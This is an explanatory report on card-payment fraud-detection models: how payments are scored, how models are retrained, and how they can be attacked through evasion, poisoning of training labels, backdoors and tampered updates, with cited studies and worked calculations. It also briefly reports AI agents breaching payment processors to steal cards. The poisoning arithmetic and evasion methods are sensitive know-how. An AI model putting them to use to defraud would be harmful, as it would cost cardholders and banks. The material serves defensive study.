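# Fraud-detection models for card payments at the terminal: how they can be manipulated, how this is detected, and how their updates are secured

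## How a card payment is scored for fraud, and where the model runs

Card fraud is the use of a card or its details without the cardholder's permission. Banks, payment processors and card networks look for it with fraud models, which are machine-learning models that score each payment for how likely it is to be fraudulent. A fraud model learns from past payments known to be either fraudulent or legitimate. Shoppers and criminals both change their habits, so the model's operators regularly retrain and replace it. Attackers can manipulate the model through the payments it learns from, which include criminals' own, or by tampering with the files of a new version as they are built, sent or installed.

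### From the tap to the answer

*Card transaction flow*, client documentation from the American bank Cross River, describes the route of a card payment. When a shopper taps a card in a supermarket, the terminal sends the transaction data to the acquirer, which is the merchant's payment bank, or to a processor working for it. The acquirer formats the request and passes it to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which carries messages between the banks. The network uses the digits of the card number that identify the issuer, the cardholder's bank, to forward the request there. The issuer approves or declines, and its answer travels back the same way. The whole process usually takes a few seconds, according to Stripe's *Card authorization explained*, and any scoring must happen within that time.

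The card network is well placed to score the request because it sees payments from many banks and shops. Visa sells issuers a scoring service, Advanced Authorization. According to Visa's *Risk Essentials*, it evaluates more than 500 attributes per transaction in about a millisecond, using models in the cloud and up to two years of account history. The score runs from 1 (least risky) to 99. Visa sends it to the cardholder's bank, which decides whether to approve the payment, as PaymentsJournal's *Using artificial intelligence Visa is combatting fraud* explains. Mastercard's *Decision Intelligence Pro* likewise gives issuers a single real-time score, and it can score payments that other networks carry.

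The issuer normally decides whether to approve a payment, with advice from the network. When the issuer's systems are down, the network decides in its place, which the industry calls stand-in processing. Visa traditionally used pre-defined rules for this, according to Visa's *Smarter STIP*. Visa (2020) then announced a deep-learning model that approves or declines payments based on past transactions. During an outage, a bad score from that model can lead to a bad decision with no live check by the issuer.

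The merchant's payment company can also refuse a payment. Adyen, a Dutch processor, applies its own risk rules and advises merchants to switch several of them off for terminals. The terminals in a store use the store's IP address, so a rule that flags many cards behind one address, though reasonable for a web shop, would decline ordinary customers at the till. Most published evidence on fraud models comes from online payments, and a signal that works there can be useless or harmful in a shop. Adyen's *Raw responses* lists both the card network and the issuer as possible sources of refusals further along the payment's route.

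Some fraud models score a payment only after it has been authorised. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe a system based on the one their industrial partner used every day. It begins with security checks at the terminal, which queries the issuer's server about the PIN, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. Hand-written blocking rules then stop the obvious frauds. Payments that pass both stages are authorised. A second set of hand-written rules and the fraud model then score each payment using more information about the card's past, and investigators phone the cardholders behind the most suspicious cases. A model used at this stage cannot stop the first fraudulent purchase, but it can get the card blocked before the next one, which is its purpose according to *Credit card fraud detection system*, a section of the online textbook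 Fraud Detection Handbook.

Visa's score, by contrast, reaches the issuer before the issuer answers. Some companies check payments both before and after the issuer answers. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the online marketplace eBay that can block a payment before the authorisation request is sent and again after the issuer replies.

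*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from the payment company Ant International, gives the most detailed account of the time available for scoring. The whole process has 250 milliseconds. Fetching the recent history of the user, the card and the device typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. The model, which runs on a server with a graphics processor (GPU), takes 46.66 milliseconds on average and at most 80.16 in 99% of cases. The rest of the time goes to other features, communication, and a final step that combines the score with rules and returns a decision. These payments are mostly online purchases, but shoppers at a till are no more willing to wait, so the figures are probably a fair guide to the order of magnitude. Visa's figure of one millisecond presumably covers only the evaluation, not the time the message takes to travel.

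### Servers, terminals and phones

Operators that say where their fraud models run place them on servers. Visa's run in the cloud and Ant International's on GPU machines. *Next-Gen AXIUM*, a paper on new devices from Ingenico, one of the largest terminal makers, also assigns model inference (running a trained model on new inputs) to the cloud. The terminals do not rely on built-in GPUs or neural processors, though certain hardware configurations may handle light AI processing locally for time-sensitive tasks. Ingenico expects the work to be divided between device and cloud next, with dedicated AI hardware perhaps added to the terminal later. Its examples of uses for that hardware are computer vision, voice and biometric recognition, not fraud scoring. Verifone, another maker, says that AI may enhance fraud prevention in its products but does not say where the models run.

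Two companies' marketing material is weak evidence on its own, but there is also a structural reason to expect fraud models to stay on servers. A terminal handles only one shop's payments, whereas the most useful information about a card is how it was used elsewhere in the past hours and days, which the network and the issuer hold. A small model in the terminal could detect oddities in the shop's own traffic, but not that the same card had just been used in another country. Breaking into the terminal would therefore usually not be enough to corrupt the model that scores a shop's payments. An attacker would have to reach a server, an update on its way there, or the training data.

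The terminal uses fixed rules for the decisions it makes alone. Under EMV, the common standard for chip cards, it compares the amount with a floor limit and then sends the payment online for authorisation, accepts it offline or declines it. Visa's instructions for American terminals that must always go online set the limit to zero. ID TECH's *Terminal risk management* describes two more checks for devices that can work offline: a counter that sends every nth payment online regardless of amount, and a list of cards to refuse. The card's chip also applies its own checks, including an offline spending limit, according to Pay.nl's *Offline pinnen*. An attacker could tamper with the settings of these rules, but could not corrupt them through training data because none of them is learned from data.

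Since 1 July 2026, shoppers in Sweden can buy essential goods such as food, medicines and fuel with a physical card and its PIN during a communications failure of up to seven days, under an agreement described in the Riksbank's *Offline payments*. No fraud model on a server can score such a payment before the goods leave the shop, so a running limit in the card's chip caps the loss instead. In *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden*, the Riksbank asks issuers to set that limit high enough to cover a household's essential purchases for one week.

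Phones that merchants use as terminals are also monitored for signs of compromise, which is separate from fraud scoring. The industry standard for these phones, introduced in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just published PCI Mobile Payments on COTS*, covers contactless cards and PIN entry on ordinary commercial phones. Intertek (2023), a testing company, explains that such phones are inherently untrusted, and that the standard compensates with software protection, monitoring, and attestation, a signed report from the device of which software it is running. Cryptomathic, which sells software for this purpose, lists back-end systems for attestation and monitoring among the minimum components, so at least part of this work happens away from the phone. Because these systems check for a compromised phone, they would not catch a stolen card used on an uncompromised one, and the fraud model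 is still needed to detect it.

### What the model looks at

A fraud model's inputs are called features. Direct features come from the payment request: the amount, the merchant, the date and time. Aggregated features summarise the card's earlier use, for example its total spending in the past seven days, its number of purchases today, or the place of its last purchase. Suppose a card is used to pay €400 in an electronics shop on a Saturday afternoon. The request itself looks normal, but the payment looks odd if spending on the card was only €60 in the whole preceding week and it was then used for three purchases in the past hour. Only the aggregated features contain that history. These features take effort to compute, so operators often prepare them in advance, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note. If the stored values are wrong, the score can be wrong even when the model is sound.

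Gradient-boosted trees have long been a standard model for this kind of data. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features (is the amount above €300? was the last purchase abroad?) that ends in a number. A single tree gives only a crude prediction, so boosting builds hundreds in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain. A formula then converts the sum of their outputs into a probability. "Gradient" refers to the calculus that shows in which direction each new tree should correct the sum. eBay's production model is of this type. Stripe, a payment processor, combined one with a neural network until mid-2022. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that removing the trees alone would have reduced recall (the share of frauds caught) by 1.5%, so its engineers redesigned the neural network to make up for them, and training time fell by more than 85%, to under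 two hours.

Newer models don't need much of this manual preparation. *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* (Flinter, 2026) describes a "large tabular model", a neural network that learns from tables of transactions by predicting what comes next, much as a chatbot learns from text. Mastercard trains it on billions of anonymised payments and plans to increase this to hundreds of billions. The model has to find patterns largely by itself, including ones for which data scientists would have added features to older models, such as a sudden spike in purchases. Flinter gives the example of a wedding ring, an expensive and very rare purchase that tends to set off false alarms in current models but that the new model more often recognises as legitimate. Mastercard intends to combine the new model with its existing ones rather than replace them outright.

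In *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) trained Visa's counterpart on about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders to predict each card's next payment and flag abnormal ones. In an offline test, it detected abnormal behaviour 111% better than the deployed system on an internal measure that Visa has not disclosed. It was not yet in full production. *TransactionGPT* (2025) presents another payment model trained on billions of transactions and lists tight limits on response time as a design constraint. According to *CADENCE* (2026), the digital bank Revolut's model PRAGMA was trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users and is used for credit scoring as well as fraud detection.

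The best evidence that these models work on live payments comes from Ant International, which randomly divided transactions between June and October 2026 among its new seven-billion-parameter model, an older neural network and periodically refitted gradient-boosted trees. Overall losses, as a share of the money paid, were 37.88% lower with the new model than with the trees. The company was testing its own product, mostly on online commerce, and the size of the gain may not carry over to shops. The new model would probably still reduce losses there, since card histories matter in both settings. Flinter says that Mastercard maintains thousands of models for different markets, uses and customers, and hopes that one large model could cut that number considerably. However, a corrupted version of a shared model would affect more payments than a corrupted version of one of the current models.

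### Thresholds and false alarms

The system declines a payment or raises an alert when the payment's score exceeds a chosen threshold. Three measures describe the result. Recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent.

Suppose a bank processes a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its model reaches 80% recall with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

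| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 1,998 | 997,002 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,798 | 997,202 | 1,000,000 |

The model catches 800 frauds and raises 1,998 false alarms, so its precision is 800 / 2,798, or 29%. A false-positive rate of 0.2% sounds tiny, but it applies to 999,000 payments, while the 80% applies to only 1,000. In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and a share *p* of payments that are fraudulent,

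precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The fraud rate in the example is realistic, at least for online payments, where Stripe also puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000. Stripe says its own system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. At that rate, with recall still at 80%, the example would have half as many false alarms (999) and a precision of 44%. Accuracy is a useless measure here because a model that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

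Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also annoys more honest customers. In practice, capacity often limits how low it can be set. Ant International intervenes in the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues model a fixed number of cases that investigators can check each day, and warn that investigators may start ignoring alerts when too many are false. Precision can also vary widely from month to month. At 80% recall, the precision of eBay's production score fell from 61.27% in April 2026 to 19.27% in May, with both measures weighted by the money involved. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to a shifting mix of fraud.

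### The retraining loop

A fraud-detection model learns from past payments labelled fraudulent or legitimate. In the retraining loop, scored payments receive these labels and become training data for the next model. According to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, investigators supply a few labels quickly by phoning cardholders, and cardholders supply more when they dispute payments. All other payments are labelled legitimate by default once enough time has passed without a complaint. If nobody notices a fraud, the next model therefore learns to treat similar payments as legitimate. Poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, can exploit this weakness. The system they studied was retrained once a day, after that day's feedback had arrived.

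Many labels arrive late. A successful dispute usually leads to a chargeback, in which the issuer takes the money back from the merchant's side. According to Adyen's *Dispute timeframes*, cardholders generally have up to 120 days to start a dispute, and in some cases 540. Most frauds come to light much sooner. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection (2022)* measured the delay in a real detection system: the bank had blocked 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and the large majority within a week to ten days. Even so, a model retrained every night has few labelled examples of a kind of fraud that first appeared that day.

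Other labels never arrive, because a payment that the system declines produces no chargeback and nobody learns whether it was fraudulent. eBay's training data for February 2026 held about 3.91 million blocked payments without labels and 2.06 million approved payments with them. Those proportions come from one online marketplace and are a poor guide to shops, although the same mechanism applies there. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats late and withheld labels as separate problems. A delay unrelated to the model's decision or to the label itself only means that performance figures are out of date, but when the model's own decisions determine which labels exist, the figures are biased and waiting longer does not help.

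One remedy is to randomly let through some payments in production that the model would have blocked and observe their outcomes, as Manapat proposes for Stripe's system in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*. This gives unbiased training data but means knowingly accepting some fraud. Qu and colleagues avoid this by using newer risk scores to estimate the outcomes of blocked payments. In a later four-month test, their method achieved 55.15% money-weighted precision at 80% recall, compared with 47.09% for the production score. However, the estimates inherit the errors of the risk scores they are based on.

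Retraining is necessary because of drift, a change over time in payments or in how payment features relate to fraud. Customers develop new habits and fraudsters find new methods, so a model can get worse even if no one changes it.

Each round of the loop produces new files for the production servers, and cryptographic hashes and digital signatures help an operator check that the right ones arrived. A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public algorithm computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces, for all practical purposes, a different hash, so the operator can detect the change by comparing the hash with the expected value. A digital signature, created with a private key, proves that the key's holder approved exactly this file. Anyone with the matching public key can verify it.

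## What counts as manipulating a fraud model

A matching hash or a valid signature shows that the right model file reached the server. An attacker can still cause that model to make wrong decisions, for example by disguising a payment or by corrupting the training data weeks before anyone signed the model. Such attacks differ in what the attacker changes, when they change it, and what access they have.

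### Five kinds of attack

In evasion, the fraudster shapes a payment so that the unchanged model scores it as legitimate, for example by spending €90 in a supermarket with a stolen card instead of €900 at a jeweller's. The payment message is accurate. With falsified input, someone alters the message on its way to the model, or the stored card history behind the aggregated features, so the model scores a payment that never took place in that form.

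Poisoning corrupts the training data so that the next model decides wrongly. It has no effect until the operator retrains. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when a certain input pattern, the trigger, appears. The model works normally on other payments. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) treats backdoors as a form of poisoning. Poisoned data is one way to plant a backdoor, but an attacker who can write to the model's files could also plant one directly. That would be a tampered update, which means any unauthorised change to the model package (the parameters, feature calculations, thresholds and settings that an update delivers).

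| Attack | What the attacker changes | When | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The payment | At the till or online checkout | A stolen card or its details |
| Falsified input | The payment message or the stored card history | Before scoring | The terminal, the connection or a database |
| Poisoning | The training data, including labels | Before retraining | Ordinary payments and disputes, or a database |
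| Backdoor | The training data or the model package | Before or after training | As for poisoning or a tampered update |
| Tampered update | The model package | While someone builds, sends or installs it | A build system, a server or a staff account |

There is little evidence on falsified input at terminals. *Detection of false data injection in point-of-sale systems during credit card transactions* (Jhansi Ida and Balasubadra, 2025) describes attackers who compromise a terminal's microcontroller, then change the amount or redirect the money. The paper presents a neural network that uses payment features and hardware measurements, such as voltage, power consumption and running time, to detect these attacks. It reports 98% accuracy and a detection time of 15 minutes. Neither figure deserves much weight, because the dataset is described as synthetic in one place and as coming from a terminal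 after a Wi-Fi attack in another. High accuracy also means little when attacks are rare. Fifteen minutes is too slow to stop a payment that takes seconds, though it might be fast enough to take a compromised terminal out of service.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Most attackers presumably want the model to accept their fraudulent payments, but *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues) lists other goals. An attacker may want to make the detector useless to the bank and its customers, perhaps by causing a flood of false alarms. Others may want to steal customer data or the model's parameters. Attackers may target one particular customer or anyone. They can also pursue several of these goals in sequence, since stolen parameters make later evasion easier.

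Carminati and colleagues describe the attacker's knowledge with five items:

Θ = (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*, *H*)

Here *D* is the training data, *X* the set of features, *f* the learning algorithm, *w* the trained parameters and *H* the victim's past payments. A "white-box" attacker knows all five, as someone working inside the bank might. A "grey-box" attacker knows how the bank calculates its features but not the data, algorithm or parameters. A "black-box" attacker knows nothing about the system, but in the study this attacker still has transactions from another period or bank and a month of the victim's history, taken for instance with malware on the victim's phone or computer.

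That is a lot to expect of someone who has merely bought a stolen card. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, therefore propose a description made for card fraud, in which a payment has three groups of features:

*x* = ⟨*x*<sub>c</sub>, *x*<sub>k</sub>, *x*<sub>u</sub>⟩

The fraudster controls *x*<sub>c</sub>, such as the amount; knows but cannot change *x*<sub>k</sub>, such as the card number; and cannot see *x*<sub>u</sub>, such as the card's earlier payments. At a shop till, *x*<sub>c</sub> is probably little more than the amount, the time and the choice of shop. The unknown part is large and includes last week's spending on the card and, as Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues point out, the recent number of frauds at that terminal, which neither customers nor fraudsters normally know.

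Fraudsters also have few chances to practise. Many attacks on image classifiers send a long series of test images and adjust each one based on the model's output. In card fraud, every test is a real payment attempt, and the fraudster may lose the card. An accepted payment doesn't clearly prove success either, because investigators may block the card afterwards. But fraudsters have the advantage that the disguise doesn't have to fool a person. As Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues note, investigators see only the few payments that look most suspicious, so getting past the automatic checks is enough.

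All these limits apply to a criminal with stolen cards. An employee who can edit labels or settings must instead get past the bank's internal controls.

### How well evasion works

Evasion needs no access to the model, so its success rate is a natural baseline for the other attacks. If criminals could disguise fraudulent payments easily and reliably, few would have reason to attempt poisoning.

In 2020 Carminati and colleagues attacked six fraud detectors using real online bank transfers, to which they had added artificial frauds. Their attacker trained a substitute model on the available data, tested possible transfers on it, and submitted only those it accepted. Between 45% and 100% of the submitted frauds went undetected, depending on the detector and the attacker's strategy. The white-box attacker, who had full knowledge of the detector, always succeeded, but extra knowledge made little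 difference among the other attackers.

Some of these detectors were weak to begin with. The bank's own system had caught only 11.5% of the artificial frauds in an ordinary test, so it is not very surprising that it missed 75–95% of the black-box attacker's transfers. The result for a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, is more informative. It had caught 96.2% of ordinary artificial frauds but missed 60–63% of the disguised ones. Getting one transfer through was also much easier than completing a series undetected. In the 45% case, the attacker aimed to make 20 transfers per victim, and the detector flagged the attack on 97% of the victims.

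Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested whether a disguise made for one model also fools another. They used 284,807 European card payments from two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. Their first target was a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. They altered the frauds it had caught with a standard formula:

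*x*\* = *x* + ε · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub>*J*)

*J* measures the model's error, and its gradient ∇<sub>*x*</sub>*J* shows which way to change each feature to increase that error. With a step size ε of 2.2, recall fell from 92% to 56%, while accuracy stayed at 99%. When 36 altered frauds were then tested on a random forest, it misclassified 34 of them too.

The 94% transfer rate is probably too high for real payments. Both models had learned from the same data, which makes them more likely to share weaknesses. A bigger problem is that the attack shifted 28 of the features by about 2.2 each. These features were anonymised mixtures of the original fields, so no shopper could make those changes, and there may be no real payment that would produce the resulting numbers. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies,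 uses the term feasibility for the requirement that an altered record remain valid and that the attacker be able to make the change.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much feasibility matters. On a dataset of online card payments, an unrestricted attack ruined a neural network's ability to rank frauds above legitimate payments. Its PR-AUC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect model, fell from 0.433 to 0.075. Yet not one of the altered records that changed the model's decision was valid. Such an attack can produce, for example, a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Zeng and colleagues then made the attack repair each record as it went along, and counted the valid records on which the model's decision changed:

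| Dataset | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Records repaired during the attack | Repaired, and only fields open to the attacker changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Online card payments | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Loan applications | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |

The figures are averages over three runs. The test set for online card payments held roughly 11,800 records, so 4.3 is very few. Loan applicants did far better because they fill in fields that the model relies on, such as income and loan amount. In the online payments, most of the signal was in fields that the attacker could not change. A fraudster in a shop does not enter a name, email or delivery address, and so probably controls even less than one online.

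But the 4.3 figure doesn't show that card fraud models are safe from evasion. The attack could change each numerical field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, whereas a real fraudster can spend €20 instead of €2,000. Zeng and colleagues also tested gradient-boosted trees only against attacks that could change any field. *FRAUD-RLA* describes an attack that chooses the controllable features freely and learns from which payments the system accepts. It reports that the attack was effective on three datasets without access to the model or the card's history. These results suggest that tiny adjustments to a payment achieve little, but that a patient fraudster with enough cards can still find out what gets accepted.

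### Three senses of integrity

An evasion can succeed even if nothing is wrong with the model's files or training. For the other attacks, it matters which of three kinds of integrity the model has lost. A model has file integrity if the file in use is the approved one, training integrity if its makers used sound data and code, and behavioural integrity if it decides as intended.

Suppose criminals plant false labels in a bank's training data, and the new model learns to accept a certain kind of fraud. The bank does not notice, so it signs the model and installs it. The signature is valid and the hash matches on every server, but the model has only file integrity, which means that every server received the same manipulated model.

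In another version of the Monday example, the data is clean, but an engineer in a hurry installs a candidate model that nobody has approved. The model may catch fraud well, and only file integrity has failed. An alarm is still justified because the bank can't tell from an unapproved file alone whether someone installed it in haste or as sabotage.

An approved model trained on clean data can still behave wrongly. If the database of card histories stops updating, for example, a card used three times in the past hour appears unused in that hour, and the scores are wrong although nobody has tampered with the model. Drift has a similar effect, but more slowly. Conversely, a handful of false labels among millions breaks training integrity but may not change any decisions.

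A backdoored model lacks behavioural integrity, because it gives the wrong answer whenever the trigger appears. A test on ordinary payments would not reveal this. Good test results are evidence only about payments like those tested, and the attacker will have picked a trigger that is unlikely to appear in them.

### Hard cases

If nobody notices a fraud, the next model learns it as legitimate. The bank in the earlier example missed 200 frauds in a million payments. If cardholders overlook one in twenty of those, ten frauds enter the training data with the wrong label. This damages training integrity, but it is poisoning only if someone made the payments to teach the next model that they are normal, rather than just to get the goods. The records could be identical in both cases, and the bank can't see the motive, so it needs the same checks for both.

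A customer who falsely disputes a real purchase turns a legitimate payment into a training example of fraud. This is not evasion in the sense used here, because the payment was genuine and the model was right to accept it. Usually the customer only wants the money back. But if a group of people disputed many genuine purchases at one shop so that the next model would decline the shop's customers, that would be poisoning. They would need no technical access, although each dispute would identify the person who made it.

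Merchants are harder to classify because they control one end of the transaction. A merchant who helps fraudsters make their payments look like the shop's normal trade is taking part in evasion, while one who makes the terminal report false data is falsifying input. A merchant who runs genuine sales for months to give the terminal a clean record before the frauds begin is also engaged in evasion, because every stored feature is true and the model is unchanged. The clean record removes an obstacle that stops most outsiders. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues point out that earlier attacks would fail against features based on the terminal's history unless the fraudsters controlled the terminal. If the frauds go unreported, the scheme also contaminates the training data.

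An insider who only raises a threshold has still tampered with the update. The training data and model parameters are unchanged, but the threshold is part of the model package. A file check catches the change if the signature covers the threshold, but not if the bank keeps the threshold in an unsigned settings table. If the insider is the person who approves updates, the change is properly signed and only behavioural integrity fails.

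Such a change can even look like an improvement. The bank in the earlier example had 80% recall, a false-positive rate of 0.2% and 29% precision. If the higher threshold lowers recall to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%, precision rises to 600 / 1,599, or 38%, and false alarms halve, but 200 more frauds get through per million payments. An honest manager might make the same change after customers complain, and it would differ from manipulation only in that the bank had agreed to it.

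### What is on record

None of the studies discussed here documents a confirmed case in which criminals poisoned or replaced a working payment fraud model. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, one of whom works for the payment company Worldline, argue that poisoning would be very hard at scale. Outsiders generally cannot reach the training data, and even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to make enough payments to matter among the huge number a production system handles. However, they add that retraining can give the most recent data a disproportionate influence, so an attacker might need fewer payments than the total suggests. They base both points on how the systems work and cite no incident for either.

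A lack of reports from banks would be weak evidence that no one has manipulated their fraud models. Banks publish little about fraud, and a bank that finds a blind spot in its model may be unable to tell whether someone put it there.

There is better evidence that criminals can break into the companies that process payments. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes an attacker's server that the security firm found exposed on the internet. AI agents had broken into three payment processors and stolen 737,793 cards and more than four million records. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), a single operator examined 26 payment and affiliate providers between 17 and 25 November, for about $3 each. The agents got in by ordinary means, using known software flaws, working staff logins, weak database passwords,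 and keys left in public code.

ThreatRoundup's account is about theft and mentions no fraud model. Copying card tables differs from changing labels or replacing a model, and a processor's customers may rely on models that run at the issuer or the card network. Still, the attackers could run commands on some of the servers and changed the access settings of at least one cloud database. Intruders with that much control might well be able to alter records too, so a processor would be unwise to assume that they can't reach its training data.

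The theft matters more directly for evasion. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues had asked how many cards attackers would need to pose a realistic threat, since they may lose a card with each failed attempt. This operator had 400,250 unexpired cards, 350 times as many as a fraudster who starts with about 1,100. But the victims mostly served online merchants, and card numbers, even with their security codes, are not enough to imitate a chip in a shop terminal. For now, having more cards to experiment with mainly threatens models that score online payments.

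## Poisoning through the retraining loop, and screening the training data

An outsider can poison a fraud model without breaking into a database, because the bank records unreported frauds as legitimate and trains the next model on them. *AdvBench*, Biarese's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, also counts any successful evasion as poisoning if the bank retrains its model periodically, whatever the thief's motive.

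Whether attack examples in the training data harm a model depends on how they are labelled. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes the two extremes for antivirus software. Engineers can add disguised malicious programs with correct labels so that the model learns to detect them, a defence called adversarial training. Adding the same programs with the label "harmless" poisons the training data.

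### Sixty frauds in one cell

Suppose a model sorts past payments into cells of similar ones, as a decision tree does, and scores a new payment by the share of frauds in its cell. The bank declines anything that scores above 18%. One cell contains 200 evening purchases of €300 to €400 in electronics shops, of which 40 were fraudulent. Its score is 20%, so the bank declines such payments. Now 60 more frauds enter the cell, all recorded as legitimate. The new score is

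40 / (200 + 60) = 15.4%,

and the next model accepts these purchases. In reality 100 of the 260 payments were fraudulent, or 38%, so the cell has become almost twice as risky while its score has dropped below the threshold.

The score falls below the threshold *t* once the number of mislabelled frauds exceeds *f*/*t* − *N*, where *N* is the number of payments in the cell and *f* is the number of recorded frauds. Here *f*/*t* − *N* is 22.2, so 23 mislabelled frauds would have been enough.

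The example ignores that the criminals can't simply make 60 purchases in this cell while the bank is declining payments there. They would need to make payments that the current model accepts but that the next model will group with the ones they ultimately want to make. Poisoning through the loop is therefore likely to be gradual, with each round of accepted frauds shifting the boundary a little.

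Cardholders can also undo the poisoning by reporting the frauds. If they report *r* of the 60, the bank corrects those labels and the score becomes (40 + *r*) / 260. Seven reports are enough to keep the score above 18%, so the poisoning works only if at least 54 frauds go unreported, which is unlikely when people read their bank statements.

Outside attackers can also influence labels at online shops through ordinary orders and contacts with customer support, according to Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*. They have fewer opportunities at a till because the customer pays on the spot, although false disputes remain possible.

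*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes indiscriminate poisoning, which makes a model worse in general, from targeted poisoning, which causes errors on chosen inputs. It treats backdoors as a separate category. A thief who uses the retraining loop presumably wants the targeted kind, because a model that declines everyone's cards would attract attention, while one that accepts a few more kinds of fraud can have the same overall accuracy as before. The payments themselves don't have to look different either. In an experiment in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), false labels cut the recorded fraud rate from 3.6% to 0.2%, and a monitor that did not use the labels raised no alarm.

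### An attack on six bank-transfer models

The most detailed test of poisoning through the retraining loop used online bank transfers. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated a thief who controls 30 customers' online accounts for two months and can watch their transfers and make new ones in their name. The bank retrains its model every week or every two weeks, and any fraud it has accepted enters the training data labelled as legitimate.

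The data came from an Italian bank and covered 475,767 transfers by 58,508 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. The legitimate transfers were real, but most of the frauds, which made up about 1% of the total, were artificial. The researchers generated these with a procedure that banking experts had validated. They trained six detectors: a logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees, a small neural network, a support vector machine and an "active learning" system. The support vector machine draws a boundary between legitimate and fraudulent transfers with as wide a margin as possible. The active learning system combined the random forest with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal payments and so reproduces abnormal ones badly.

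In the three scenarios, the thief knew everything about the detector, only its features and retraining schedule, or nothing. In the last two, the thief first tried each transfer on a substitute model trained on older data from the same bank. This model rejected about nine out of ten transfers.

Without full knowledge, the thief stole between €42,000 and €388,000 in total, or roughly €1,400 to €13,000 per victim. The detectors caught a fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims, and the bank then froze the account. The median time to detection ranged from under three days to 16 days. Knowing the detector's features did not consistently help the thief.

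With full knowledge, the thief stole between €213,000 and €1.03 million and was never caught. Evading detection was easier in this case because the thief could test every transfer on an exact copy of the detector and submit only those that passed.

The detectors differed widely. The table gives averages over the three strategies tested, assuming a thief who knew nothing about the detector and a bank that retrained every two weeks. The false-positive rates come from a test without the attack.

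| Detector | False-positive rate | Money stolen | Victims protected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Active learning | 9.4% | €52,800 | 85% |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €54,700 | 89% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 5.0% | €186,700 | 71% |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €256,500 | 63% |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €266,800 | 59% |
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | €290,800 | 61% |

The two detectors that lost the least money also raised the most false alarms, and across the whole table, losses fall as the false-positive rate rises. Some of the two detectors' advantage may therefore come from being stricter, so the results don't establish that random forests resist this attack best. All six detectors were also far stricter than a card issuer could be in practice. Stripe wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and a bank that declined one honest customer in twenty at the till would soon get complaints.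 Paladini and colleagues point out that a detector is harder to attack when it flags payments more readily, so one with a realistic false-positive rate would probably have let more of these frauds through.

Very few records were poisoned. When the thief lacked full knowledge, accepted frauds made up between 0.0115% and 0.0240% of the transfers, or about 55 to 114 payments (two to four per victim). With full knowledge, there were 99 to 203 such payments.

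### Poisoning or plain evasion?

These results do not show how much of the stolen money was due to poisoning, because an accepted fraud can make the next one easier even if the bank never retrains. The detectors' aggregated features excluded known frauds but included accepted ones. A first transfer to an unfamiliar account looks unusual. Once the bank has accepted it, the account is familiar and the customer's average transfer may have risen, so a second transfer looks more normal even though the model has not changed.

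Separating the two effects would have required a run with retraining switched off, but the researchers report only runs with retraining every week or every two weeks. The sums stolen rose by 21% to 128% a week on average, but this growth doesn't separate the effects either, because the simulated thief was designed to try for more each time.

A bank that retrained weekly generally did not lose noticeably more than one that retrained every two weeks, which suggests that retraining on false labels did not drive the thefts. The clearest exception was when the bank used the neural network and the thief had full knowledge. The bank then lost €729,000 to €914,000 with weekly retraining and €461,000 to €555,000 with two-weekly retraining. Poisoning may well be the reason, but weekly retraining presumably also gave the thief more rounds in which to raise the amounts.

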